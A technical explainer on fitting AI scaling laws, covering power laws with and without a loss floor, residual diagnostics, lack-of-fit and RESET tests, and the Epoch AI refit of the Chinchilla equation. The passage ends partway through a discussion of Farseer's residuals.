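# Choosing the curve in AI scaling-law fits, and how far capability forecasts can be trusted

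## What is fitted when AI capability is plotted against compute?

A scaling law is an equation that relates an AI model's performance to the resources used to train it. Researchers estimate the equation from models they have already trained, most of them fairly small, then use it to forecast how well a much larger model will perform. AI companies rely on these forecasts because they can usually afford to train their largest model only once. People outside the companies use similar curves to argue about how soon AI systems will reach some level of ability.

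*Ambiguous Fits* (Mlodozeniec and Frei, 2026) divides scaling-law fitting into four stages. A team designs a recipe (the architecture, the mixture of training text, the settings), trains models at several scales, measures each model, and fits an equation to the resulting pairs of scale and performance. The team then extrapolates from this equation to forecast performance at scales beyond those it tested.

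### The two axes

The horizontal axis usually shows compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used in training. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) approximated this number as C ≈ 6ND, where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of training tokens (words or pieces of words). Processing one token takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as many operations, which brings the total to six per parameter per token. A model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens needs about 6 × 10^23 FLOP.

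The choice of vertical axis is more contentious. Most scaling laws use loss, a model's average prediction error on text held out from training, so lower is better. A language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and its loss on each token is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the one that did. With natural logarithms, an average loss of 2 means that the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the correct tokens was e^-2, or about 13.5%.

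Most people judge a model's capability by its benchmark score, the share of questions or tasks it gets right, rather than by its loss. Kaplan and colleagues themselves warned that smooth improvement in loss may hide what look like qualitative changes in ability. But the method was first applied to loss and works best there, so the equations are easiest to learn with loss.

### A straight line and a bent one

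The simplest candidate is a pure power law:

L = A C^(-a)

In the power law L = A C^(-a), L is loss, C is compute, and A and a are constants to estimate from the data. Taking logarithms of both sides gives log L = log A - a log C, so the power law is a straight line with slope -a when both axes are logarithmic. A researcher can extrapolate by extending that line.

Kaplan and colleagues found lines of this kind with models of up to 1.5 billion parameters. They first measured the exponent a as 0.057, then as 0.050 after correcting for training settings that wasted some compute. With an exponent of 0.050, ten times the compute lowers the loss by about 11%, and halving the loss takes roughly a million times the compute.

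A line like this cannot go on forever, because it would eventually bring the loss as close to zero as anyone liked. Text is not perfectly predictable: at most points several different words could reasonably come next, and no amount of training removes that uncertainty. Kaplan and colleagues saw no flattening in their own data but wrote that it had to come. The usual repair is to add a floor, E, which the loss approaches but does not pass:

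L = E + A C^(-a)

The excess loss, L - E, is the part that more compute can still remove. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020) plotted this quantity, which it called "reducible loss", against compute for several kinds of data, but for language it showed only the full loss. Subtracting the floor restores the straight line, since log(L - E) = log A - a log C. Without the subtraction, the curve flattens as compute grows.

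The best-known estimate of a floor for language comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, and fitted

L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

The first term, the floor, is 1.69. The second is the loss added by having too few parameters, and the third is the loss added by too little training text. The fits implied that developers had been building models too large for the amount of text they used. To check this, the researchers trained Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, with the same compute as Gopher, an earlier model four times its size. Chinchilla did better on a large range of tasks, and people still call the equation by the model's name.

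The Chinchilla equation has two inputs, parameters and text, where the simpler form has one. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) derives the best split of a fixed compute budget between the two for such equations. Along that split, both terms shrink at the same rate as compute grows, with an exponent of (0.34 × 0.28)/(0.34 + 0.28), or about 0.15. The equation then becomes E + A C^(-a), with E = 1.69 and a ≈ 0.15. The table lists the resulting values, and its last column shows the predictions of a pure power law, with no floor, fitted to the first two rows.

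| Compute (FLOP) | Excess loss | Loss with the floor | Pure power law through the first two rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^18 | 1.85 | 3.54 | 3.54 |
| 10^20 | 0.91 | 2.60 | 2.60 |
| 10^22 | 0.45 | 2.14 | 1.91 |
| 10^24 | 0.22 | 1.91 | 1.41 |
| 10^26 | 0.11 | 1.80 | 1.03 |

Excess loss roughly halves with every hundredfold increase in compute, all the way down. The total does nothing so regular. By 10^24 FLOP the pure power law has gone below the floor, to a loss that no model could reach if the floor is right. (The rows from 10^24 on are extrapolations for the floored equation too, since they lie beyond the runs behind the fit.)

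The two teams' exponents, 0.05 and 0.15, differ mostly because the first describes total loss and the second describes excess loss. On log-log axes, the slope of the floored curve at any point is -a(L - E)/L, which is about -0.054 at 10^20 FLOP and only -0.018 at 10^24. The slope at 10^20 FLOP is close to what Kaplan and colleagues measured, though some of the agreement may be luck because the two teams used different text.

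Both equations are functional forms, meaning types of equation with the constants left to be estimated. There are others, such as the one *Skaling* (2026) proposes. Choosing among them is harder than the table suggests, because the floor can't be observed directly. It has to be estimated in the same fit as A and a, and Zhao notes that an error in the floor distorts the exponent. Even the Chinchilla constants are in some doubt, because *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, disputes the confidence intervals that Hoffmann and colleagues reported for them.

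### Fitting the constants

Once a researcher has picked a functional form, each data point has a residual, which is the observed value minus the value on the fitted curve. Ordinary least squares chooses the constants that minimize the sum of the squared residuals. Because of the squaring, one large residual can count for more than several small ones.

Researchers usually run the procedure on logarithms, partly because a pure power law then becomes a straight line and the best line has an exact formula. Logarithms also give equal percentage errors equal weight. A 1% error counts the same at a loss of 4 as at a loss of 2, whereas on the raw scale, after squaring, the error at 4 would count four times as much.

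With the floor E included, the logarithm of E + A C^(-a) is not a straight line in log C, so a computer has to search for good constants from many starting points. Hoffmann and colleagues did this. They still measured residuals in logarithms, but instead of squaring them they used the Huber loss, which grows more slowly for large residuals and so limits the influence of outliers.

### The average and the spread around it

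If a team trained the same model many times and changed only the random seed (the number that fixes the starting parameters and other chance elements of a run), the results would differ a little. At each level of compute, results vary around a true average, and a fitted curve estimates only that average.

This means that a residual has two ingredients:

observed value - fitted value = (observed value - true average) + (true average - fitted value)

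The first bracket is real scatter, and the second is the error of the curve. A plot of residuals shows only their sum, which causes most of the difficulty in reading such plots.

The average gives a forecast its central value, and the variance largely sets the width of the forecast interval, the range meant to contain the future result with a stated probability. Uncertainty about the curve itself widens the interval further. In a made-up example, results scatter with a standard deviation of 0.01 among small models and 0.03 among large ones. A researcher who has equal numbers of each and assumes they share one standard deviation will estimate it at about 0.022. The resulting "95%" interval for a large model will contain the result about 86% of the time, even if the curve is perfect. Statisticians call variance that changes along the horizontal axis heteroskedasticity.

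Published work focuses much more on a forecast's central value than on the interval around it. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a forecast of GPT-4's final loss from a power law with a floor, fitted to runs that used at most one ten-thousandth of the compute. OpenAI made the forecast shortly after the run began, and it proved highly accurate. This is an impressive test of the curve but almost no test of an interval, because a single accurate forecast is about equally consistent with a narrow spread and a wide one.

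Measuring the spread takes repeated runs, which are expensive. Kaplan and colleagues put the variation between seeds at roughly 0.02 in loss. That is about 2% of the drop from 10^18 to 10^20 FLOP in the table above (0.94), but it would be about 18% of the drop from 10^24 to 10^26 (0.11) if it stays at 0.02 at that scale. *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks* (2025) describes a cleaner design, in which the researchers estimated the expected loss from five seeds before fitting a curve with a floor. Repeats like these let researchers measure the scatter without assuming any curve.

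### One recipe or many

All the fits so far come from controlled experiments, in which one team trains models of several sizes with the same recipe and decides what varies. OpenAI's forecast depended on this control, as its small runs used the same methodology as GPT-4.

Most people outside the large companies cannot train a ladder, so they collect published results for models by many developers, estimate the compute of each, and fit a curve to all of them. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, call this the observational approach. It costs little, and the models together span a much wider range of compute than any single family. But unlike the models in a ladder, they also differ in training text, architecture and the skill of their developers.

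Ruan and colleagues handle this by giving each model family (models built by one developer with one recipe at several sizes) its own line:

log(error) ≈ α_f + β_f log(compute)

The subscript f marks the family. A lower α_f means a better result at the same slope, and β_f is the rate of improvement. Within each family, a combined measure of benchmark performance was close to a straight line in the logarithm of compute, and the line explained more than 90% of the variation. The lines differed between families because some recipes produce more capability from the same compute.

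Fitting one line through all the model families at once puts every difference between their recipes into the residuals, where it looks like noise. If the families differ in slope, this apparent noise can also grow with compute, because lines with different slopes move apart. For example, two families that start with the same error, but whose errors fall with exponents of 0.05 and 0.06, will differ by about 10% after a ten-thousandfold increase in compute, even though neither has become less predictable.

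Real differences in slope can be far larger than that. *AI Cartography* (2026) reports a fit to pooled benchmark results in which the slope could vary with the benchmark, the architecture and other groupings. The slope's standard deviation was 94.4% of its average. With that much variation, a single "scaling law for AI" is close to meaningless unless the models and benchmarks are specified.

### When the points fan out

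Suppose someone plots results against compute and the points scatter more widely at higher compute. There are several possible explanations, and more than one can be true. Larger models may be harder to predict. The curve may have the wrong functional form, so that its errors grow with compute. Or the plot may mix model families that would each lie close to a line of their own.

The scatter of points does not always widen as compute increases. Hoffmann and colleagues found larger residuals among their low-compute runs, at or below 10^21 FLOP. The best loss at each level of compute also followed a slightly curved path on logarithmic axes, so projections from their smallest models differed from projections from larger ones. The larger residuals alone don't show that small models are erratic.

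The diagnosis matters because different causes need very different remedies. If large runs really are less predictable, a better equation will not help. A laboratory should then widen its forecast intervals, test the model at intermediate points during training, and have safeguards ready for a result well above the central forecast. A regulator should rely less on forecasts and insist on tests of the finished model.

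If the equation is wrong, the laboratory should make a new forecast rather than widen the interval around the old one. The central value has to move, possibly by a lot, and the interval might even shrink. The laboratory should refit with another functional form and check the result against larger runs that it kept out of the fit. A regulator should ask to see that check.

When a fit pools models from different developers, how much the scatter matters depends on who is using the fit. A laboratory that has trained its own series of smaller models knows its recipe, so it can ignore most of the scatter among other developers' models. For a regulator who knows only how much compute a developer plans to use, the differences between recipes create uncertainty about what the model will be able to do. The regulator can reduce that uncertainty by obtaining results from the developer's own smaller models.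 Without those results, a rule that sorts models by compute alone will treat quite different systems as equals.

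## How can the wrong curve make the spread seem to grow?

A badly chosen equation can leave residuals that grow with compute, even if repeated training runs would give identical results at every scale. Squaring the residuals and averaging them shows how, because the average can be split into real scatter and the error of the curve.

### Noise and curve error in a squared residual

Let x be the logarithm of compute, Y the result of one run at x, μ(x) the true average of all such runs, and f(x) the fitted curve. The two ingredients of a residual are then the scatter, Y - μ(x), and the curve error, μ(x) - f(x). Squaring their sum gives the square of each plus a cross term, 2[Y - μ(x)][μ(x) - f(x)]. Now take the average over many runs at the same x. The curve error is the same number for all of them, and Y - μ(x) averages to zero because μ(x) is the average. The cross term therefore vanishes,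 leaving

expected squared residual at x = σ²(x) + [μ(x) - f(x)]²

where σ²(x) is the variance of the noise at x. Buja, Berk and colleagues (2014), in *Models as Approximations, Part I*, derive this for straight-line fits, but the argument works for any fixed curve. (A curve lies a little closer to the runs used to fit it than to new ones, so the formula is exact only for new runs.) Nothing in the derivation requires constant noise. As *Assumption Lean Regression* (2018) points out, noise that averages zero everywhere can still have a variance that depends on x, so both terms may grow at once.

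Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.01 at every scale, and the curve is exact for small models but 0.05 too low for large ones. The typical residual (the root mean square) rises from 0.01 to about 0.051. Someone who looks only at residual size will conclude that large models are five times harder to predict.

A wrong average curve can enlarge the residuals without spreading equal-compute runs apart. For example, three small runs with the same compute might have residuals of -0.01, 0 and +0.01, while three large runs with the same compute have +0.04, +0.05 and +0.06. The large runs' residuals are all higher, but they are no farther apart than those of the small runs. Calculating the residuals subtracts the same fitted value from every result at a given compute, which leaves the variance at that compute unchanged.

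To spread them apart takes either noise or some difference between the models that the horizontal axis leaves out. If a plot pools several kinds of model, each with its own average, then

variance at x = average variance within each kind + variance of the kinds' averages

The last term includes the differences between model families, which matter only to a forecaster who doesn't know the recipe.

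### A straight line through a bent curve

The effect of a wrong functional form is easiest to see without any noise at all. Suppose the true law is

L = 1.7 + 10^(-0.3x)

where x counts powers of ten of compute above some starting point. A researcher who doesn't know about the floor of 1.7 fits a straight line to ln L. With one run at each of x = 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, least squares gives ln L ≈ 0.932 - 0.104x. The table shows the residuals from this line. Its last column shows what happens if the researcher has ten runs at each of the three smaller scales and only one at each of the two larger scales.

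| x | Loss | ln L | Residual, one run per scale | Residual, mostly small runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.700 | 0.993 | +0.061 | +0.035 |
| 1 | 2.201 | 0.789 | -0.039 | -0.034 |
| 2 | 1.951 | 0.668 | -0.056 | -0.020 |
| 3 | 1.826 | 0.602 | -0.018 | +0.049 |
| 4 | 1.763 | 0.567 | +0.051 | +0.149 |

With one run per scale, the residuals are positive at both ends and negative in the middle, and they don't grow with compute. But a researcher who took them for noise would estimate a standard deviation of about 0.06, or 6% of the loss, even though repeating a run in this example would give the identical result. Buja and colleagues describe the general mistake of ignoring a curve's misspecification and so treating its error as noise.

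The last column looks much more like growing unpredictability, since the residual at the largest scale is over four times as large as any among the small models. The law is the same and there is still no noise; only the distribution of runs across scales has changed. The thirty small runs dominate the fit, so the line follows them closely and the two large runs end up far above it. This kind of imbalance is common because small runs take little compute.

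Buja and colleagues prove that the best straight line depends on where the data lie along the horizontal axis if and only if the true average is curved. The textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) similarly warns that the best straight-line approximation to a curve may be poor, and that how poor depends on the distribution of the data. Two teams using data from different ranges could thus study the same law and report very different rates of progress. The loss falls by 18% between x = 0 and x = 1, but by only 3% between x = 3 and x = 4.

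Either team might not notice a problem, because almost any smooth curve looks straight over a short enough range. With runs at x = 3, 3.5 and 4, the largest residual from a straight line is about 0.002. Kaplan and colleagues reported that loss varied by roughly 0.02 between seeds. That would be about 0.011 in ln L at that point, enough to hide the bend.

Analysts who try to separate shift from spread by comparing models with the same compute usually have to group them, because published models rarely match exactly. In the evenly spaced example, the line's error changes from -0.018 to +0.051 between x = 3 and x = 4. Models scattered across that power of ten would seem to differ by up to 0.07 in ways the fit couldn't explain, even though all of them lie exactly on the true curve. The groups need to be narrow enough that the fitted curve's error hardly changes within them.

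### Why the error grows beyond the data

The straight line is least accurate where forecasters most want to use it. At x = 6, it predicts a loss of 1.36, while the true law gives 1.72.

The direction of this error isn't an accident of the numbers. Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, proves a proposition about any quantity that is a sum of power laws,

F(N) = a₁N^α₁ + a₂N^α₂ + ...

with positive coefficients and fixed exponents. Canale's subject is the effort needed to keep AI models of growing size N within a safety target, with one term for each kind of risk. But the mathematics applies equally to a loss curve with a floor, since a constant is a power law with an exponent of zero.

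The proof starts from the local slope of F on log-log axes, which is an average of the exponents weighted by each term's share of the total. As N grows, terms with larger exponents take up a larger share, so the slope can only rise (at a rate equal to the variance of the exponents under those weights). In the five-scale example, the floor makes up 63% of the loss at x = 0 and 96% at x = 4, so the slope rises from -0.111 to -0.011.

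The slope of a least-squares line is an average of the local slopes over the range of the data, so it can't exceed the local slope at the largest N. Canale also shows that the line can't lie above the true curve at that point. Beyond it, the true curve rises at least as fast as the line (or falls no faster), so the line under-predicts by an amount that never shrinks.

A forecast that under-predicts loss is too optimistic, and so is a forecast from small models that under-predicts the effort needed to make a larger model safe. In a simulation with made-up constants, Canale fitted a power law to small models and got an exponent of 0.91, but the fastest-growing of the risks that developers corrected had an exponent of 1.15.

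There is also a little evidence from real models. Canale trained openly released Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters and measured how much compute it took to correct the risky attitudes they expressed. The exponent was 0.48 over the whole range, but the local slope rose towards 1 between the larger models. A sum of power laws would produce this rise, but other mechanisms could too, and the result comes from one small pilot with one training method.

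The proposition holds only under certain conditions. Canale notes that a fit to small models can over-predict instead if one of the terms levels off or vanishes at large scale. The proposition also does not apply to a benchmark score that cannot pass 100%, because such a score is not a sum of growing power laws. Finally, the proof assumes exact data. With random noise in the logarithms, the fitted line under-predicts on average, but a particular line may over-predict or under-predict.

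An error in the horizontal axis can also bend the plot, even if the equation is right. Suppose excess loss is exactly proportional to N^(-α), where N is a model's true parameter count, but the researchers record N + c. On log-log axes, the downward slope against the recorded count is then α(1 + c/N). If c is 40 million, the slope almost doubles for a model with 42 million parameters and hardly changes for one with 16 billion. The plot is therefore steeper among small models than among large ones, much as it is when a researcher leaves out the floor.

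Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, tested this on the Chinchilla data. They added constants from about -40 million to +40 million to every model's parameter count and refitted the equation for each constant. The exponent for parameters moved from 0.199 to 0.481, and the floor from 1.565 to 1.897. Multiplying every count by the same factor left the exponent largely unchanged, because this only shifts the points sideways on a logarithmic axis.

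The researchers found that the main Chinchilla results, including the advice to use about 20 tokens of text per parameter, held up despite sizable errors in the counts. But a shift in the floor can badly distort a plot of excess loss even when the advice about how to divide a budget still holds.

### One floor for several families

Each error described so far shifts all the runs at a given compute level together. When a plot pools several model families, a wrong constant can also spread the families apart.

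Suppose three families have floors of 1.65, 1.70 and 1.75, as they might if their developers measured loss on different text. In every other respect they follow the same curve. An analyst who assumes one floor for everybody subtracts 1.70 from each loss and plots the logarithm of what remains. Each family then deviates from its true position by

ln(1 + d/excess loss)

where d is the family's own floor minus 1.70.

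| True excess loss | Family with floor 1.65 | Family with floor 1.70 | Family with floor 1.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | -0.05 | 0 | +0.05 |
| 0.3 | -0.18 | 0 | +0.15 |
| 0.1 | -0.69 | 0 | +0.41 |
| 0.06 | -1.79 | 0 | +0.61 |

On the plot, the three families start close together and then spread apart, even though neighbouring families stay 0.05 apart in raw loss in every row. The spread seems to grow because a log scale shows ratios, and the fixed gap becomes a larger fraction of the excess loss as that loss shrinks. In the Chinchilla fit, excess loss falls from 1.0 to 0.1 as compute grows by about six and a half powers of ten, a range that a plot of real models could cover.

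Once the true excess loss drops below 0.05, the loss of the family with the lowest floor falls below 1.70. Subtracting 1.70 then gives a negative number, which has no real logarithm, so the family disappears from the plot. If the analyst discards those points, the fit leaves out the models with the lowest losses.

The families differ at equal compute, so some of the spread is real. A forecaster who knows only a model's compute should allow for a difference of 0.05 in loss in either direction, whether the model is small or large. The spread seems to grow only because the fit uses the same floor for every family, and giving each family its own floor would remove that growth.

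### The same noise on two scales

Even with the correct floor, the choice of scale can make constant noise look as if it grows. Suppose results vary between seeds with a standard deviation s in loss, at every level of compute. A small change in L changes ln(L - E) by that amount divided by L - E, so the spread in log excess loss is approximately

s/(L - E)

With s = 0.02 and the excess losses from the Chinchilla equation, the spread in log excess loss is about 0.022 at 10^20 FLOP and 0.18 at 10^26, an eightfold increase. If the researcher plots ln L instead, without subtracting the floor, the spread grows only from 0.008 to 0.011. In raw loss it doesn't change. The runs are the same in each case, so whether large models look noisier depends on the scale used to measure loss.

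The reverse happens when the noise is constant in the logarithm, which means that results miss the average by about the same percentage at every scale. The spread in raw units is then proportional to the quantity itself, so it narrows for a quantity that falls with compute, such as loss, and widens for one that rises. For example, if researchers measure the length of the tasks a model can complete, a 20% error is 12 minutes for a one-hour task and two hours for a ten-hour task.

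Biologists have argued about this choice for years, because they fit power laws to quantities such as animals' metabolic rate and body mass. They traditionally fit a straight line to the logarithms, which assumes constant percentage errors. From 2008, Gary Packard and others criticised this method and recommended fitting the power law directly to the raw data. The standard way of doing that assumes errors have the same absolute size for a mouse and an elephant.

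Xiao, White and colleagues (2011), in *On the use of log-transformation vs. nonlinear regression*, tested both methods on simulated data with known errors of each type. Each method generally did better when its own assumption about the errors was true. When the assumption was false, a nominal 95% confidence interval could contain the true value as rarely as 20% of the time. They then compared how well the two assumptions fitted 471 published datasets. Percentage errors fitted better in 68.6% of them and constant absolute errors in 16.6%, with the rest too close to call.

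The choice between fitting logarithms and fitting raw data can change the central estimate as well as the spread. For the metabolic rate of mammals, the fit to logarithms gave an exponent of 0.74, close to the 0.75 that a well-known theory predicts. The fit to raw data gave 0.91. With the first exponent, a mammal ten times as heavy uses about 5.5 times as much energy, and with the second, about 8 times as much. The two confidence intervals don't overlap. The estimates differ because a fit to raw data gives most weight to the largest animals. Xiao and colleagues found that the data strongly favoured percentage errors, which supports the exponent of 0.74.

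Packard (2014) replied in *On the use of log-transformation versus nonlinear regression* that the comparison had mixed up the shape of the errors with whether their variance grows. One candidate model had lognormal errors (normally distributed in the logarithm) that grew with the size of the animal, while the other had errors that were normally distributed in raw units and stayed constant. If the first fitted better, the comparison couldn't show whether this was because of the shape of its errors or their growing variance. It also left out other functional forms, including a power law with an added constant, which has the same form as a scaling law with a floor.

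Packard re-examined 82 of the datasets and presented four in detail. In one, a single point looked like an extreme outlier on a log scale, but in raw units it lay close to a straight line with a nonzero intercept. The point looked like an outlier because the log scale was combined with an equation that had no constant term. Packard picked the 82 datasets haphazardly and did not tally the results, so the cases show that these problems occur in published data but not how common they are.

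Another of the four datasets needed both repairs, because the original curve was wrong and the spread in raw units really did grow. With normally distributed errors that were allowed to grow, adding a constant to the power law changed the exponent from 0.70 to 0.80 and improved the fit by about 15 points on the Akaike information criterion. This measure penalises extra constants, and biologists commonly treat a difference of more than 2 as meaningful. When Packard kept the added constant but forced the variance to stay the same at every size, the fit became worse by more than 750 points.

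## How do residuals show that a curve is wrong?

When a fitted curve matches the true average, its residuals are only noise, so a model's compute doesn't help predict whether its residual is positive or negative. A wrong curve leaves residuals that depend on compute or on another variable that analysts can plot. Analysts usually look for this dependence by eye before running formal tests.

### Residual plots

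The usual first step is to plot each residual, e = y - f(x), against the logarithm of compute. In the five-scale example, the residuals from the straight line form a U because the data follow a curve.

This plot never shows an overall tilt, because least squares makes the residuals average zero and have no correlation with x, but it can still show a bend. The plot also understates the misses at either end of the data, because a point there pulls the line towards itself. The residual at the largest scale is 0.051, but a line fitted to the other four points misses that result by 0.127.

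If compute is the only input, plotting residuals against the fitted value, f(x), adds nothing, since it is the plot against compute reversed and stretched. It helps when the equation has two inputs, such as parameters and training text, because the fitted loss combines them. But a small model trained on a lot of text and a large model trained on little can have the same fitted loss and opposite errors, so it helps to plot residuals against each input too. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025) made this kind of comparison in *Predictable Scale*, using about 1,000 language models. The Chinchilla equation's predicted loss was too low for models trained on little text and too high for models trained on a lot. They attribute these errors to the equation's use of a single exponent for data, because in their results the benefit of extra text depended on the size of the model.

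When a fit pools several developers' models, the analyst should also average the residuals within each model family. If a family has n models and the residuals have standard deviation s, an average more than about 2s/√n from zero suggests that the family needs its own intercept. But the average can miss a difference in slope. A family that improves faster than the pooled line may have positive residuals among its small models and negative ones among its large models, which can average to zero. Plotting each family's residuals against compute would show the difference.

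Residuals may also drift with release date, because better training recipes let newer models reach a lower loss with the same compute. A plot of residuals against release date understates this drift if newer models also tend to use more compute, because the fitted compute slope then includes part of the effect. If ln L changes by g per year at fixed compute, and r is the correlation between release date and log compute, the slope of the residuals against date is g(1 - r²). With r = 0.9, the plot shows only 19% of the real effect. Including release date in the fit alongside compute recovers the rest.

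### Streaks of the same sign

The eye finds patterns in noise easily, so it helps to count. The runs test puts the residuals in order of compute and counts the streaks in which neighbouring residuals share a sign. With n₁ positive and n₂ negative residuals in random order, the expected number of streaks is

1 + 2n₁n₂/(n₁ + n₂)

A curve that is too high over one range and too low over another produces fewer streaks than this.

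In the five-scale example, the signs are + - - - +, which makes three streaks, and the formula gives an expected number of 3.4. Half of all possible orderings of two plus signs and three minus signs have three streaks or fewer, so three streaks is not unusual. If the team trains three models at each scale and the noise is too small to change any signs, there are still three streaks, but now among fifteen residuals. The expected number is then 8.2, and the chance of three or fewer is 0.3%.

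The runs test doesn't account for the size of the residuals, so it can't distinguish a harmless bend from a serious one. It also misses an error that changes sign from one scale to the next.

### The lack-of-fit F test

Replicates allow a much sharper test. The lack-of-fit F test compares the noise among them with the distance between the curve and the average result at each scale. For k scales, n training runs and a curve with p constants,

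F = [Σ m_j(ȳ_j - f_j)²/(k - p)] / [Σ(y_ij - ȳ_j)²/(n - k)]

Here m_j is the number of runs at scale j, y_ij is the result of run i at that scale, ȳ_j is the average result and f_j is the fitted value. Statisticians call the top of the fraction the lack-of-fit mean square and the bottom the pure-error mean square. If the curve is right and the noise has the same variance at every scale, both estimate that variance and F should be close to 1.

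Suppose a team trains three models at each of the five scales, and ln L varies between runs at the same scale with a standard deviation of 0.001. The table gives typical values for the straight-line fit.

| Source of variation | Sum of squares | Degrees of freedom | Mean square |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lack of fit | 0.0339 | 5 - 2 = 3 | 0.0113 |
| Pure error | 0.00001 | 15 - 5 = 10 | 0.000001 |

F is about 11,000. If the straight line were correct, F would exceed 3.7 only 5% of the time, so the team can rule it out. Even if the noise were 0.01, F would be over 100.

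The test's result depends on what counts as a replicate. Suppose the three models at each scale came from different developers and their results varied with a standard deviation of 0.05. The pure-error mean square would rise to 0.0025 and F would drop to roughly 6, although the line would be just as wrong. The test also can't detect an error that is the same for every run, such as an evaluation fault that adds 0.05 to every ln L, because the fitted intercept absorbs it.

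The test is impossible with only one run per scale. Each result is then its own average, so the pure-error sum of squares and its degrees of freedom are both zero, and the denominator of the fraction becomes 0/0. A gap between a result and the curve could be noise or curve error, and we can't tell which from the data.

### RESET

The economist James Ramsey proposed a test in 1969 that doesn't need replicates. His regression equation specification error test, or RESET, adds powers of the fitted value to the equation and checks whether they improve the fit. For a straight line with fitted values ŷ, the larger equation is

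y = a + bx + cŷ² + dŷ³

If the line is right, c and d should be close to zero. The test statistic is

F = [(RSS₀ - RSS₁)/q] / [RSS₁/(n - p - q)]

where RSS₀ and RSS₁ are the sums of squared residuals before and after the analyst adds q powers.

Five runs, one at each scale, are enough to run RESET with ŷ² as the only added term. Adding it reduces the sum of squared residuals from 0.0113 to 0.00027, which gives an F of about 80, well above the 18.5 needed for significance at the 5% level with so few data. RESET can therefore detect the bend in data on which the lack-of-fit test can't be run.

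RESET adds a squared term to the straight line and treats whatever error remains as noise. In the example, the remaining error has a standard deviation of about 0.012, twelve times the real noise between runs. Most of it is curve error that the squared term failed to remove. RESET can therefore show that a particular curve fits better than the straight line, but not that the curve fits well enough.

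The test also misses errors unrelated to the fitted value, such as a difference between two model families that cover the same range of loss. The standard version of RESET can give false alarms if the variance of the residuals changes with compute, which needs separate tests. For an equation with a floor, the analyst regresses the residuals on the powers of ŷ and the derivative of the fitted curve with respect to each constant. The derivatives allow for small shifts in the constants when the powers are added.

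### The fault in the Chinchilla fit

The best-known case of residuals showing that a scaling-law fit was wrong is the Chinchilla equation. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Tamay Besiroglu and three colleagues at Epoch AI, a research organisation, reconstructed the data from a figure in the original paper. Each point's position gave the model's size and compute, and its colour gave the loss to within about 0.01. They recovered 245 of the more than 400 runs and set aside five outliers, in which the models had very little training text for their size.

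With the published constants, the residuals did not centre on zero. Besiroglu's team refitted the same equation, and the new residuals clustered tightly around zero, with a better fit for 90% of the runs. The team traced most of the problem to rounding. The original paper gave the exponent for training data as 0.28, but comments in its source files gave 0.2849. At 100 billion tokens, rounding the exponent to 0.28 raises the data term by about 13%, which adds roughly 0.04 to the predicted loss, twice the variation between seeds that Kaplan and colleagues reported.

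Restoring the missing digits made the two fits' residual plots look almost the same, but a second fault remained. A likelihood ratio test, which compares how probable the data are under two sets of constants, still favoured the new fit, with a p-value of about 10^-16. One of the original authors confirmed that this was because their optimizer minimized the average error per run instead of the sum. The averages were so small that the optimizer stopped before reaching the best constants.

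The confidence intervals also suggested a problem with the fit. Hoffmann and colleagues reported that the best model size grows with compute raised to a power between 0.454 and 0.455. Besiroglu's team found an 80% interval about 50 times as wide. Since the width shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, an interval as narrow as the published one would have required about 600,000 runs. The published interval came from bootstrapping, which refits the equation to many random resamples of the data and measures how much the constants vary. If the optimizer stops early, the constants hardly move from their starting values, so the interval comes out too narrow.

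*Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) repeated the check from the published figure and got an interval about 0.045 wide, compared with the reported 0.001. It reproduced the narrow interval by starting every refit from the constants that fitted the full data. This is compatible with the explanation that the optimizer stopped too soon, because a shared starting point does the most harm in that case.

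The residuals therefore came from wrong constants, and the functional form did not need replacing. With new constants, the same equation fitted the data well, apart from the five outliers. The refit raised the floor from 1.69 to 1.82 and cut the recommended amount of training text from about 70 tokens per parameter to about 20, which agreed with the original paper's other two methods.

Li and colleagues had a similar problem fitting their own equation, Farseer. They ran an ordinary regression from more than 30,000 starting points, and its errors were still about ten times as large as those from their step-by-step fitting method, so a poor fit from one optimizer is weak evidence against an equation.

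### Residuals that led to a new term

In other cases the equation does need to change. In *Fault-tolerant foundation models*, McCourt, Fiete and Chuang (2026) studied language models for chips that save energy but make arithmetic errors. They simulated the errors by setting random blocks of four numbers to zero during training and use. The experiment covered 16 model sizes, from 7.9 million to 930 million parameters, and 17 error rates, with two seeds for every setting.

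They fitted the Chinchilla equation separately at each error rate, then averaged the residuals at each model size. Averaging over many runs cancels much of the noise and leaves the curve error. At every error rate above zero, the averages followed a clear curve. The researchers responded by adding a squared term to the part of the loss that depends on model size:

ln(size term) = α₀ - α₁n - α₂n²

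where n is the logarithm of the number of parameters relative to a fixed size. A positive α₂ means that the size term falls faster and faster as models grow. With this term, the residuals shrank to about the size of the variation between repeated runs.

A wrong floor can also bend a plot, and McCourt and colleagues had fixed the floor at 1.55 for every error rate. Raising it to 1.85 did not meaningfully change α₂. They also subtracted the fitted effect of training text from the raw results and could see the bend without assuming any formula for model size. Together, these checks are good evidence for a bend within the tested range. It is less certain that the squared term describes larger models, because the team judged it on the same runs that led them to propose it.

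### Do Farseer's residuals look like white noise?

Li and colleagues checked residuals when fitting Farseer. Their equation has one part that depends only on model size and another, B(N)D^(-A(N)), that describes how much a model with N parameters benefits from training text D. They subtracted the second part from every result. If that part was right, the remainder should have been the same for all models of a given size, apart from noise. They then subtracted the average remainder at each size and checked whether the deviations looked like white noise (random values with no pattern).

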